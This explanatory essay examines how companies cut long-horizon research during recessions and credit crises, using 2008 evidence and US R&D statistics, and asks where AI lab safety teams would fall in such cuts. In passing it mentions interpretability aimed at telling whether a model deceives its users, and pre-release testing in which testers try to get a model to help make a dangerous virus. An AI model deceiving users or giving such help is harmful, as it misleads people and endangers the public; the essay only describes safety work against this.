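# How long-horizon corporate research fares in downturns, and what that implies for AI lab safety teams

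## What long-horizon research is and how companies pay for it

Companies pay for research because they hope to earn money from it later. Some of it pays off within a year or two, for example when engineers improve a product already on sale. Long-horizon research takes many years to pay off, if it ever does.

When money runs short, managers rarely cut everything by the same percentage. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024), in *Research and/or Development?*, looked at roughly 1,100 US public companies during the 2008 financial crisis. Those that most needed to refinance their debts cut R&D (research and development) sharply, and almost all of the cut fell on research rather than product development.

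AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety teams, whose main job is to prevent harm from their employers' models. Some of their work closely resembles long-horizon research, because it concerns models that nobody has built yet and no product depends on it. After AI share prices fell in the autumn of 2026, it became a practical question which research a company would cut first when short of money, and where safety teams would fall in that order.

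### Research, development and the split between them

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) defines research as the "planned, systematic pursuit of new knowledge or understanding". Development uses existing knowledge and practical experience to make new or better products and processes. The NSF divides research into basic research, which seeks knowledge "without specific immediate commercial application or use", and applied research, which aims at a specific problem or commercial objective.

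A battery company could do basic research, applied research and development. A chemist who studies how ions move through a family of crystals, with no product in mind, is doing basic research. The chemist moves to applied research by looking for a crystal that could replace the flammable liquid inside a battery. Development starts when engineers turn the chosen crystal into a cell that can be made in a factory and used in a car.

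The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the NSF's statistical office, surveys companies every year about how they divide their spending. The 2007 figures below, from just before the financial crisis, are as reported by Mezzanotti and Simcoe. The 2023 figures come from NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

| Type of work | Share in 2007 | Share in 2023 | Spending in 2023 |
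|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 74.4% | 79% | $568 billion |
| Applied research | 21.4% | 15% | $110 billion |
| Basic research | 4.2% | 6% | $43 billion |

Research as a whole slipped from about 26% of the total to 21%, and applied research accounts for all of the fall. The comparison is a loose one. The survey changed in 2008, and in 2023 some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. A longer series, NCSES's *U.S. business R&D expenditures, by type of R&D*, points the same way: research made up about 29% of the total in 1970, 28% in 1995 and 22% in 2008, and it was still at 22% in 2022. (The total itself keeps growing. SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a bulletin on regional innovation policy, puts it at $765 billion for 2024.)

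The figures in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* imply that companies carried out about nine-tenths of US development that year but less than a third of basic research. The national totals also include work by universities, government laboratories and non-profits.

These categories are only a rough guide to how long a company has to wait for a return. Most basic research is long-horizon, and so is a good deal of applied research, but development can be slow too. A new jet engine can spend ten years in it. The split also depends on how each company sorts its projects, and the Census Bureau, which runs the survey with NCSES, lists differences in interpretation as a source of error. Outsiders can't easily check the split, because public companies often publish a figure for total R&D but don't systematically say how much of it is research. That is why Mezzanotti and Simcoe had to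 work with confidential Census records. A company could halve its research, spend the savings on development, and report the same R&D figure.

### Who pays

Head office can charge every division a levy, say 1% of its sales, to fund a central laboratory, a research unit that no product division controls. AT&T's Bell Labs and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) are the famous examples. The laboratory's budget doesn't depend on pleasing any one division, so a project can run for ten years. Division heads tend to see the levy as a tax. Someone who runs a printer business, and whose bonus depends on this year's profit, gets little from a physicist's work on crystals and has a reason to ask for a lower rate. Because the levy is a share of sales, the laboratory's income also drops when sales drop, even if nobody has decided to cut it.

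Divisions can also hire the laboratory for particular jobs. Contract work is easy to defend in a budget meeting because it has a user and a deadline. But few managers will commission research that finishes after they have moved to another post, so a laboratory that depends on contracts gradually shifts towards applied research and development.

Companies also fund research with outside money. Of the $722 billion that US companies spent on R&D in 2023, $86 billion came from others, according to NCSES: $32 billion from the federal government, $28 billion from other US companies and $26 billion from foreign companies, mostly foreign parents paying their American subsidiaries. A government contract can keep a laboratory funded through a bad year for the company, but most industries can't count on one. Aerospace firms received $19 billion of the federal money, and the federal share of corporate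 R&D funding fell from about 11% in 2011 to about 4% in 2023, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures in EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending*.

That leaves the company's own funds, which covered 88% of the total in 2023. Money the company has already raised from shareholders or lenders counts as its own. But Mezzanotti and Simcoe note that research is harder to finance from outside than other investment, because its results are mostly intangible. A bank can seize and sell a factory it has lent against, but it can do very little with a half-finished idea, particularly if the people who understand the idea have left.

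A company funds its central laboratory from surplus profit, which is what remains after it has paid its running costs, its interest and the dividend that shareholders expect. Research spending is small relative to sales but can be large relative to this surplus. Among US companies that do R&D, the R&D they perform comes to about 5.1% of sales, which puts research at roughly 1% and basic research at about 0.3%. A company with $10 billion in sales might have $500 million left over each year and spend $100 million of it on the laboratory. If sales fall by 5% and other costs stay the same, the whole surplus disappears. The company then has to fund the laboratory from savings, new debt or the dividend, and the laboratory will face questions about what it has produced recently.

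This is also why central laboratories tend to belong to dominant companies. In a crowded market, rivals push prices down towards costs, which leaves little surplus. A company with a monopoly, a strong patent or a long lead has more to spare and can expect to keep more of the benefit from its laboratory's discoveries. For a young company that doesn't yet make a profit, the surplus is whatever investors have put in beyond what the current products need, plus whatever more they can be persuaded to add.

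### Four kinds of downturn

People use the word "downturn" for several kinds of trouble, and a company can be in one of them without the others.

In a recession the whole economy shrinks. Most companies lose sales at the same time, and most recover those sales within a few years. Loans may stay available, and central banks usually cut interest rates, so a company with sound finances can often borrow enough to keep operating until its sales recover.

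In a credit crisis, banks and bond investors stop lending or ask for much higher rates, and a company with healthy sales can become desperate for cash because an old loan happens to fall due then. Mezzanotti and Simcoe based their study on this accident of timing. They took the long-term debt that each company had to repay within a year, as of 2007, and divided it by the company's cash and other liquid holdings. Companies with a higher ratio had a greater need for lenders in 2008, when credit was scarce.

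An industry slump hits one line of business while the rest of the economy carries on. Oil companies went through one after the middle of 2014, when the oil price fell by more than half and the US economy kept growing. Rivals weaken together in such a slump, which may change what they cut. A company that stops developing products while its competitors carry on will fall behind them. *Financial Stress Can Squeeze the ‘R’ Out of R&D* (2023), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a conjecture by Mezzanotti and Simcoe that firms will reduce development in a crisis only if their rivals face similar problems. If they are right, companies should be more likely to cut development in an industry slump than when they are in financial trouble alone.

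Finally, a single company can lose its market power when its main patent expires, a rival brings out a better product, or a court breaks up its monopoly. The profits that paid for the laboratory then go away, possibly in the middle of a boom, and usually don't come back.

A fall in demand and a shortage of cash can push research in opposite directions, so confusing them can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Mezzanotti and Simcoe give a simple example. Suppose a company learns that it will earn nothing next year, after which business will return to normal. The company puts off developing an improved product that would be ready next year, because it wouldn't earn anything that year. Research that takes two years to produce results is still worth doing, and may even look better than before, because the alternatives have got worse. Now suppose demand is fine but the company can't borrow. It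 may need the money committed to a distant project for next month's bills, so the long-term project becomes the risky one to keep.

The year 2008 brought both problems at once. National totals could have shown only a modest change in research even if the crisis mattered a lot, because two strong forces partly cancelled out. Mezzanotti and Simcoe dealt with this by comparing companies within the same narrow industry, which faced roughly the same customers but differed in how much debt was about to fall due. Their result is therefore mainly evidence about credit, and tells us much less about what a company with plenty of cash would do in an ordinary recession.

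A company that expects its sales to return has a reason to keep a research group that it would struggle to rebuild. A company that has lost its monopoly for good may sensibly decide that it can no longer afford the group. That laboratories survived some past recession is therefore weak evidence that such a company will keep its own.

### What AI safety teams do

Safety work at AI companies falls into three groups, though one person may well do more than one kind.

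Long-horizon safety research deals with the problems of future models, and no product release depends on it. Interpretability is an example. A trained model consists of billions of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns of activity inside it correspond to which concepts, and how the model gets from a question to an answer. They hope that an inspector will eventually be able to tell from the inside whether a model is deceiving its users. If most of these researchers took a year off, the next model would probably still ship on time. (The boundary moves, though: Anthropic already uses some interpretability methods when it examines new models before release.)

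Release-linked safety work covers the testing, monitoring and safeguards that a launch, a customer or a law requires. For instance, before a company releases a new model, testers with a background in biology may try to get the model to help them make a dangerous virus. If it gives them real help, engineers train it to refuse and build filters to block such requests, which may delay the launch.

Policy and governance staff write a company's rules for itself and deal with governments. At Anthropic, they work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document on how the company plans to handle the risks of more capable models.

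Only part of what AI lab safety teams do is research in the NSF's sense. Interpretability clearly is, and while most of it is applied research, some is basic. Testing a model before launch is closer to development, and some of that testing is routine checking that wouldn't count as R&D. Policy work falls outside the NSF's definitions. Figures on corporate research budgets are therefore directly relevant to long-horizon safety research but only loosely relevant to the teams' other work.

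AI labs also fund long-horizon safety research much as other companies fund a central laboratory. Customers don't buy interpretability research, so its budget has to come from the top of the company. Much of that budget is computing power, and the chips that run a safety experiment could be serving paying customers or training the next model instead. When chips or cash are scarce, everyone can see what the experiment takes from other work, but its benefit is years away and hard to measure.

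For these reasons, it is natural to compare safety teams with corporate research laboratories, and to expect them to suffer when laboratories do. They can also be compared with protective functions such as airline maintenance or workplace safety, which bring in no revenue either. An airline keeps its maintenance crews because without them regulators would ground its fleet, and planes would eventually crash. The crews' budgets face a different danger from a laboratory's. When they do their job well, nothing goes wrong, and a manager looking for savings may take several quiet years as proof that the company could manage with fewer of them.

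One way to decide which comparison fits a team is to ask what would go wrong in the first few months after it stopped work. If a launch would stall or a customer would leave, the team is closer to airline maintenance. If most interpretability researchers stopped work, not much would go wrong for quite a while, so they are closer to the chemist and the crystals. Policy and governance staff are harder to place, because they don't do research in the official sense and whether anyone outside would notice their absence depends a good deal on what the law requires of the company that year.

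## What economic theory predicts and what national figures show

Economists disagree about what a sensible company does with its research when sales fall. Some expect it to do more because its staff have less other work, while others expect it to do less because money is short or because a recession is a poor time to launch anything new. Since the 1950s, American companies' total R&D has tended to grow more slowly or shrink in recessions, which mostly supports the second view. National figures are much less informative about long-horizon research, and several of the theories imply that research should move differently from development.

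### Reasons to do more research in a slump

The optimistic view goes back to Joseph Schumpeter (*Business Cycles*, 1939), and Philippe Aghion and Gilles Saint-Paul revived it in *Virtues of Bad Times* (1998). It rests on opportunity cost, which is what a company gives up by putting people on one task instead of another. Suppose an engineer can either keep a production line running, which earns the company $2,000 a day when orders are strong, or improve the manufacturing process. In a recession the line stands idle half the time, so a day spent on it earns only $1,000. If the better process will eventually be worth as much as before, working on it now costs the company $1,000 a day less in lost earnings.

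Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, applies the same logic to retraining workers, retooling a factory and upgrading equipment. Start-ups with new ideas can also hire people whom established firms lay off. Recessions don't seem to make researchers less inventive, either. Barlevy cites the economist Zvi Griliches, who found that a given amount of research effort yields about as many patents in bad years as in good ones.

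The argument for doing more research in downturns only works if research and production compete for the same people or equipment. Ouyang (2011) points out in *R&D, Liquidity Constraint, and the Schumpeterian View* that if research mainly used manufactured goods, companies should do more of it in booms. Griliches answers that research mainly uses labour, but this is less convincing for a central laboratory than for a factory. A physicist who studies crystals wasn't running the production line, so a drop in orders doesn't free up any of the physicist's time. AI companies may fit the theory better, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. If customers send fewer requests and the company can't hand the chips back, it can run experiments on the idle chips at little extra cost.

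Weak demand may also change what kind of work a company prefers. Gustavo Manso and co-authors (2019) distinguish exploitation (getting more out of what the company already knows) from exploration (looking for something new). They argue that falling demand pushes firms towards exploration, because improving a product that few people are buying brings in little. The same reasoning applies to Mezzanotti and Simcoe's example in the previous section, of a company that expects to earn nothing for a year. If this is right, research should make up a larger share of R&D spending in a recession, even if the total falls.

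### Reasons to do less

In *Volatility and Growth* (2010), Philippe Aghion, George-Marios Angeletos, Abhijit Banerjee and Kalina Manova accept that research may be cheaper in a slump but doubt that companies can take advantage of this. A long project costs money for years before it earns any. If an emergency comes up in those years and the company can't borrow to cover it, it has to abandon the project, and an unfinished project is worth very little.

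A made-up example shows why this hurts long projects most. Suppose that in normal times a company has a 5% chance each year of an emergency it can't cover. A one-year project then has a 95% chance of being completed, and a five-year project has about a 77% chance. In a recession, the yearly risk rises to 15%. The one-year project's chance drops to 85%, which the company can probably accept, but the five-year project's drops to 44%. The long project has lost more than two-fifths of its expected value, though its science may be as promising as ever and it may have been the better investment before the recession.

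Barlevy explains that when a company's profits fall in a downturn, it needs to borrow more of what it spends on research. At the same time, households draw down their savings to make up for lost income, so there is less money to lend. Companies may suspend projects they have already started and put off new ones.

Barlevy doesn't think credit is the full explanation, and offers another that would apply even to a company with plenty of cash. When a company brings out a new idea, its rivals study it and build on it. A patent makes this easier, since the company has to describe the invention in detail to get one. Rivals take much of the profit within a few years, so the inventor earns most of its reward early. It wants those early years to fall in a boom, when customers are spending, and therefore does its research in booms too.

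One objection is that a company could do the research in the slump, while it's cheap, and hold the results until the economy recovers. Andrei Shleifer argued in 1986 that firms would save their innovations for good times, and Patrick Francois and Huw Lloyd-Ellis later showed that firms which do so should concentrate their research in recessions. Barlevy replies that companies don't wait. Griliches observed that inventors usually apply for patents soon after a discovery, presumably because someone else might file first.

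Barlevy's argument applies much less to long-horizon research. If a project will take ten years, nobody knows whether it will finish in a boom or a recession, so a company gains little by starting it in a boom. The argument best explains why a company would delay work that it could sell next year, and most of that work is development.

Ouyang makes the related point that research is cheaper during a recession but will earn less if business is still bad when the results arrive. Companies therefore have good reason to cut research if slumps in their industry drag on, and less reason if the industry recovers quickly, particularly when the research pays off late. So an AI company's response to a fall in demand should depend a lot on whether its managers expect customers to come back.

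The last reason to expect cuts is that managers' interests can differ from the company's. Jeremy Stein (1989) studied managers who care about today's share price when investors judge the company by its current profits. Investors can see those profits, but they can't easily see when a manager has given up something valuable to raise them. Such a manager may cut research and protect development, which supports sales sooner, even if both are worth the same to the company in the long run. This can happen without a downturn, but disappointing profits make it more tempting.

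### How a longer wait changes the mix

Mezzanotti and Simcoe set out a simple model of how a company divides its budget between research (R) and development (D). The company earns profits from its stock of knowledge. Part of that stock, a fraction δ, goes out of date each year, and new R&D adds to it:

knowledge next year = (1 − δ) × knowledge this year + R^α × D^γ

The exponents α and γ measure how productive research and development are. The model multiplies the two terms, so each type of work is more useful when there is more of the other. Engineers need discoveries to work on, and a discovery earns nothing until someone develops it.

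If research and development paid off equally fast, the company would move money between them until the last dollar spent on each added the same amount of knowledge. If N is the total new knowledge, and R and D are the amounts spent on research and development, an extra dollar of research adds αN/R and an extra dollar of development adds γN/D. Setting the two equal gives R/D = α/γ, so the company splits its budget according to how productive each one is.

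Now suppose that research takes k years longer than development. The company cares less about money that arrives later, and the discount factor β measures by how much. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar next year is worth 1/1.05, or about 95 cents, today. Waiting k extra years multiplies the value of research by β k times over, and the long-run ratio becomes:

R/D = β^k × α/γ

Take α/γ = 0.4, so that without any extra wait the company would spend 40 cents on research for each dollar of development, and let research take five years longer. At a discount rate of 5%, the ratio is 0.4 × 0.78, or 0.31. At 15% it is 0.4 × 0.50, or 0.20. Out of an R&D budget of $100 million, research gets about $24 million in the first case and $17 million in the second, although nothing about the science has changed. (US companies' actual ratio in 2023 was about 0.27, going by the spending figures from NCSES.)

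A rise in costs, by contrast, reduces the total amount of research and development a company buys but doesn't change the share that goes to long-run research. Suppose that researchers, engineers and everything they use become 20% more expensive. The company will buy less research and less development, because some projects that were just worth doing no longer are. But both have become more expensive by the same proportion, so the company has no new reason to move money from research to development.

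So if a company cuts research much more than development, a general rise in costs isn't enough to explain it. The company might have started to discount the future more heavily. A yearly risk of having to abandon a project, as in the earlier example, has much the same effect. One activity might also be harder to cut and rebuild than the other, or falling behind rivals might be more dangerous in one of them.

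The ratio describes a company in a steady pattern, which a downturn disrupts. Mezzanotti and Simcoe warn that when research and development mature at different speeds, the best response to a temporary shock is hard to work out, and the mix of the two may shift for a while. As rough arithmetic, one year at 15% followed by four at 5% would lower the ratio only from 0.31 to 0.29. A single year of high rates therefore seems too weak to explain why companies with debts falling due in 2008 made almost all their cuts in research. Mezzanotti and Simcoe conclude that adjustment costs and competition both played a part.

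### What R&D does over the business cycle

Barlevy compared US economic growth from 1954 to 2002 with two measures of companies' R&D: inflation-adjusted spending and the number of scientists and engineers they employed. The headcount is a useful check because spending could also fall if research became cheaper. The two measures moved closely together, and at least one fell in almost every recession. The exception was the early 1980s, when R&D kept growing at about the same rate as just before.

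Barlevy used the accounts of individual public companies to test whether a lack of credit was responsible. If companies would like to do more research in recessions but can't pay for it, those with plenty of money should do more. Barlevy looked at firms with at least $50 million in cash and firms with a net worth of at least $150 million, in 1996 dollars, roughly the top third on each measure. Their R&D growth dipped in recessions even more clearly than that of other firms, and it also fell in the early 1980s. A longer paper by Barlevy, *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), checked other measures of financial health, including fixed assets and short-term and long-term debt, and again found that R&D fell in recessions regardless of a firm's finances.

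This is fairly strong evidence that cash reserves don't by themselves protect R&D, but it comes from public companies, which tend to be large and can raise money more easily than most. Even the poorest of them may not have been very short of credit.

Other countries look similar. Sedgley, Burger and Tan (2018), in *The Symmetry and Cyclicality of R&D Spending in Advanced Economies*, used figures for 22 countries between 1982 and 2011. They found that when a country's economic growth is one percentage point higher, business R&D also grows about one point faster. The effect was about equally strong in good years and bad ones. (Economic growth on its own accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in R&D growth, so plenty of other things matter.)

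Sedgley and colleagues show with a model that credit limits can produce that symmetry, even though one would expect them to matter mostly in bad years. A company that is always short of credit spends whatever it can get, so its R&D rises in booms and falls in slumps by similar amounts. A company that can always borrow keeps its R&D steady. Only a company that can borrow enough in normal years but not in a recession cuts R&D in bad years without adding much in good ones.

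R&D still moved about one for one with the economy after controlling for the amount of credit going to companies. R&D did grow faster when credit grew faster, but mainly when interest rates were also high. That suggests companies were borrowing more because they had more projects to fund, not because banks had become more willing to lend. Tight credit made bad years worse in the full data, but the effect did not appear in the data from before 2007.

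For the United States in 2009, the estimates imply that R&D growth should have dropped by 9.7 percentage points. About half of that came from the recession alone and half from the recession and the credit crisis acting together, so the unusually bad credit crisis may have roughly doubled the drop. US business R&D actually shrank by 5.4% that year, which was 9.3 percentage points below its average growth rate.

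Aghion and co-authors (2012) studied French firms, using records of missed payments to identify those likely to struggle to borrow. R&D at those firms rose and fell with business conditions, while at firms without credit problems it moved in the opposite direction, as Schumpeter would have expected. This is hard to reconcile with Barlevy's finding that R&D fell with the economy even at cash-rich American firms. The results may differ because the samples contain different kinds of company, or because a clean payment record and large cash holdings measure different things.

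Ouyang's study of 16 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1998 partly reconciles the two sides. Industries have their own booms and slumps, which don't always match the national ones, so Ouyang compared each industry's R&D with its own output. The results varied widely. R&D rose and fell strongly with output in aerospace and in the stone industry. In five of the 16 industries, R&D moved in the opposite direction to output, but this relationship was statistically significant only in petroleum refining.

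Oil refiners also had by far the highest net worth for their size, more than twice the average, so they might be the one industry that could afford to act on Schumpeter's logic. But drug and electronics companies held more cash and government securities for their size than refiners, and electronics R&D still rose and fell with output.

When Ouyang pooled the other 15 industries, a 10% rise in an industry's output was associated with a 1.5% rise in its R&D. This relationship disappeared once Ouyang accounted for changes in net worth, which suggests that R&D had been following the companies' finances. After Ouyang also adjusted for how long slumps tend to last, a 10% rise in output was associated with a 3.3% fall in R&D. Strictly, that last figure describes an industry whose slumps reverse quickly. It suggests that the opportunity-cost effect exists but that other forces usually outweigh it.

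The 1.5% is also much smaller than the figure for national output. An earlier study by Ouyang of 20 industries gave a similar 1.4%, but in Barlevy's 2007 paper a 10% rise in national output went with a 6.9% rise in R&D. Ouyang explains the gap by the fact that industries move together, and R&D in one industry tends to follow output in the others as well as its own. On these numbers, a slump confined to one industry should harm R&D much less than a national recession of the same depth. But the estimates come from manufacturers that funded R&D out of established businesses, and may not apply to companies that depend on new money from investors.

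Barlevy's theory about rivals also has some support. Sedgley and colleagues report that Kira Fabrizio and Ulya Tsolmon (2014) found that R&D follows the economy more closely in industries where products go out of date quickly and patents give weak protection. We would expect this if companies were racing to collect their profits before others caught up. AI looks like this kind of industry, since a leading model may hold its position for only a few months.

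These studies give good evidence that companies spend less on R&D in a recession, and that a shortage of credit is only part of the reason. But they all use total R&D, so they don't show which kinds of R&D companies cut first.

### Research and development in recent US recessions

The official statistics give a rough split of the total. The table uses figures from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, which cover universities, government laboratories and non-profits as well as companies. Amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

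| Year | Basic research | Applied research | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 42.0 | 56.5 | 169.4 |
| 2001 | 46.4 | 64.2 | 168.0 |
| 2002 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 177.0 |
| 2003 | 54.8 | 61.0 | 175.6 |
| 2007 | 66.5 | 83.7 | 227.7 |
| 2008 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 259.6 |
| 2009 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 256.0 |
| 2010 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 251.3 |
| 2019 | 104.8 | 130.1 | 430.3 |
| 2020 | 111.6 | 132.4 | 472.5 |
| 2021 | 118.6 | 143.8 | 526.4 |

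Basic research grew through all three recessions, but companies do less than a third of it, so this is weak evidence of how corporate research fared. Federal funding for university R&D also rose, from $33.7 billion in 2008 to $38.7 billion in 2010, in 2017 dollars.

Applied research looks more fragile. It fell by about a fifth in 2002, after the dot-com crash, and by 13% between 2007 and 2009. Both figures warrant some caution. Most of the 2002 fall reversed within a year, and companies can't usually dismiss and replace a fifth of their researchers that fast, so part of that fall may be survey noise.

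The second drop happened mainly in 2008, the year the survey changed. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) says that the change doesn't appear to have affected the split between research and development. But development supposedly jumped 14% that year, during a financial crisis, so neither number is strong evidence.

Business-funded development also had periods of stagnation and decline, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by type of R&D and source of funds*. In 2017 dollars, spending was slightly lower in 2005, years after the dot-com crash, than in 2000 ($192.6 billion versus $193.3 billion). It later fell about 8%, from $229.3 billion in 2008 to $211.5 billion in 2010, before recovering to $227.1 billion in 2011.

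Companies as a group cut development in the years after the financial crisis, while those that urgently needed to refinance in 2008 mainly cut research. Both can be true because nearly all companies faced weak demand, but most didn't have a large debt falling due at the height of the crisis. Mezzanotti and Simcoe note that Cohen's 2023 study of the national figures also seems consistent with companies turning to longer-term work when demand is weak.

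Business funding for R&D rose by $30 billion after inflation in 2020, despite the recession, and by another $42.5 billion in 2021. The recession was very deep but officially lasted only two months, and central banks moved quickly to keep credit flowing. Most of the growth in 2020 went to development, which rose by nearly 10%, while applied research rose by less than 2%. This may be a sign that companies put off longer-term work even when they had money, although laboratory closures could have produced the same pattern.

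Growth in business funding then slowed from $34 billion in 2022 to less than $5 billion in 2023. The 2023 reporting change explains some of the slowdown, but it's impossible to tell from the published totals how much. Interest rates may also have contributed, since they had risen steeply by then and higher rates should hit research hardest. NCSES estimates that growth picked up again to $17 billion in 2024.

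### The long decline of corporate science

American companies have been shifting their R&D spending from research toward development for decades, in good years and bad. NBER's *Financial Stress Can Squeeze the ‘R’ Out of R&D* (2023) charts business spending on both from 1993 to 2015, in 2012 dollars. Research stayed close to $50 billion a year until 2003 and then rose slowly to about $75 billion, while development more than doubled over the whole period, from $125 billion to over $250 billion.

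The gap between research and development spending grew fastest in the boom of the 1990s. Between 1993 and 1999, development spending rose from $125 billion to almost $200 billion, while research spending hardly moved. Companies had plenty of money in those years and chose to spend it on development, so a recession can't have been what held research back.

Part of the change comes from a 1998 revision to how NCSES divides up business R&D, which lowered the share counted as basic research. NCSES warns against directly comparing figures from before and after the revision. But the revision doesn't look large enough to explain the whole gap. Recorded national spending on basic research fell from $36.7 billion in 1997 to $34.8 billion in 1998, after growing by about $4 billion the year before. This suggests the revision lowered the figure by perhaps $6 billion, while development spending grew by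 many times that amount.

Counts of scientific papers measure corporate research without relying on company accounts. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, in *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), found that scientists at large American companies in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to place less value on companies' scientific research, though not on their patents. They connect the decline with globalisation and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. A company that makes many kinds of product is more likely to find a use for an unexpected discovery than one that makes a single kind.

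Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer (2021) found that companies do more research when their own inventions draw on it, and less when their competitors' inventions do. This is close to Barlevy's worry about imitation, but the effect plays out over decades rather than over the business cycle. A company that sees others profit from its science has a reason to do less of it permanently, however well the economy is doing.

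Companies often wait for a bad year to close a laboratory they stopped believing in long before, so this long retreat is easy to mistake for the effect of a downturn, even though the downturn affected only the timing of those closures. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a promising laboratory closes because the company ran out of cash in a particular month, the closure will look like part of a general decline in later statistics.

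## Which research companies cut in the 2008 financial crisis and other credit shocks

When American companies cut research in 2008 because they had debts to refinance, they reduced basic research by no more than applied research, Mezzanotti and Simcoe found. So the companies can't simply have dropped whatever takes longest to pay off.

### A shortage of money without a shortage of customers

Debts that fell due in 2008 help researchers separate the effects of a shortage of money from those of a loss of customers, because companies had usually agreed to the repayment dates years earlier, before anyone knew that loans would be hard to get that year.

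Two companies that make the same kind of pump, with the same customers and similar prospects, might each have $200 million in cash and $400 million in long-term loans. One might have to repay $150 million of its loans in 2008, and the other only $50 million. The company with the larger repayment has to find new lenders when credit is scarce, or save cash wherever it can. Its ratio of debt due to cash is 0.75, compared with 0.25 for its rival. That gap of 0.5 is about one standard deviation in the sample, so it is a fairly ordinary difference between companies.

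Repaying loans can leave a company with less money for research even if the loans didn't fund that research. Many companies fund R&D from profits or shareholders' money, but they repay loans from the same bank account.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe combined two Census surveys, one covering 2002 to 2007 and its replacement covering 2008 to 2012, and matched them to companies' published accounts. They left out financial firms and regulated industries. Companies also reported in the surveys how much R&D they expected to do the following year, so any cuts that heavily indebted companies were already planning should appear in their 2007 forecasts. Allowing for those forecasts barely changed the results.

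The forecasts also show that companies had little warning. Actual R&D was close to their predictions in 2006, 2007 and 2009, but fell 15% short on average in 2008.

Two other checks support the idea that a lack of money caused the cuts. R&D at the exposed companies had not been growing more slowly than at their peers in the years before the crisis. And the cuts came mostly from companies that were already financially weak, with a lot of debt, little cash compared with their earnings, or small dividends. Financially stronger companies seem to have made their repayments without cutting R&D much.

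### What the exposed companies cut

For each half-point difference in the ratio, total R&D fell by about 8% relative to other companies in the same narrow industry. The table breaks this down by type of work. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors that Mezzanotti and Simcoe report.

| Type of work | Estimated change | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| All research | −14% | −25% to −3% |
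| Basic research | −10% | −20% to −1% |
| Applied research | −15% | −26% to −4% |
| Development | −1.5% | −9% to +6% |

Suppose a company spends $100 million on R&D, split like the average American company's in 2007, with about $26 million for research and $74 million for development. Slightly larger estimates that also account for the company's size and profits imply that it would cut about $4 million from research and $1 million from development, so four-fifths of the cut would come from roughly a quarter of the budget.

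These estimates are less exact than they look, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The ranges for research and for development overlap, and development may have fallen by several per cent without the study detecting it. When Mezzanotti and Simcoe analysed the level of R&D spending instead of its growth, their estimate for total R&D was about twice as large.

Labour made up about two-thirds of the savings. The number of scientists and engineers working on R&D fell by about 10% for a half-point difference in the ratio, so companies did more than freeze pay or trim travel budgets. They didn't hand more of the work to contractors. The same companies also cut their spending on buildings and equipment by about 4%.

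The exposed companies did not make up for the cuts in 2009. They seem to have tried to catch up in 2010, but their R&D growth fell behind again in 2011, and by then some companies had dropped out of the data. Mezzanotti and Simcoe suggest that the cost of replacing highly skilled staff may explain the slow recovery. A company that has let its crystal physicists go may be unable to replace them even if its funding recovers within a year.

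They also looked at patents and how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of an invention's influence. A full-point difference in the ratio was associated with 19% fewer citations over three years and 16% fewer over five. For the half-point difference used above, citations were 8% or 9% lower. The number of patents fell by much less, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

That pattern makes sense if companies mainly cut research. In the same data, patenting follows development spending about twice as closely as research spending, so a company can lose a good deal of research while its patent count holds up. If companies had cut only their weakest projects, citations would probably have held up better than the patent count, but they did worse. The cuts may still have been justified, since some companies may have been doing more research than was good for them, and even valuable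 research can be worth giving up to avoid defaulting on a loan.

The method compares companies with one another, so it can't measure how much corporate research fell in total. If every American company had cut its research by a further 5% in 2008, these estimates would be the same. The data also don't cover individual projects, so they don't show whether a ten-year programme ended or only lost two staff.

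### Basic research was not the first to go

The estimated fall was about 10% for basic research and 15% for applied research. This doesn't fit the usual explanation for cuts to research, which the NBER digest also gives, that research pays off later and less certainly than development. By that reasoning, companies short of cash should cut basic research more than applied research.

Those two figures count against the idea that companies in trouble cut their longest projects first and their shortest last. They are not evidence that companies protected basic research, because the gap between them is well within the margin of error.

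Differences between industries also suggest that companies were not mainly trying to shorten the wait for a return. For a half-point difference in the ratio, research fell by about 18% at computing and IT companies (the group that AI companies would belong to) and by 17% in a mixed group of other industries. At life-science and chemical companies it fell by only about 1%, or 7% after allowing for company size and profits. Projects in these industries are notoriously long, so these companies should have had the most to cut if the aim were faster returns.

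Those firms may still have cut research as deeply as others did, because the confidence interval for the change in their research spending runs from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 23%. The estimate for their total R&D is more precise, at −2% with a range of −12% to +7%, and suggests that they cut less than other firms. Heavy spending on research doesn't seem to have protected them, since Mezzanotti and Simcoe found no sign that research-intensive industries in general made smaller cuts.

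The result for basic research also needs caution. Survey respondents may struggle to separate basic from applied projects, particularly when one central laboratory does both. If they divide the laboratory's budget by a rule of thumb, the two will appear to fall together even if the laboratory cut one more than the other. Some of the 1,100 companies presumably do no basic research, which would make the average fall look smaller. Basic research also took only about 4% of companies' R&D money in 2007, so companies that needed cash quickly may have left it alone because cutting it would save little.

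So a long horizon probably makes research more vulnerable to cuts, but not in proportion to the horizon's length. The risk changes most sharply between research and development, and something about development seems to protect it.

### Why companies protected development

One possibility is that development is harder to stop and restart than research. A half-finished product has suppliers, test schedules and perhaps a launch date, while a research group can often do a little less for a year. Mezzanotti and Simcoe looked for evidence of this in two ways.

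They started with companies that spent more of their R&D money on materials and sundries, which are easier to cut than salaries. These companies cut total R&D somewhat more than others did, but they didn't divide the cuts differently between research and development.

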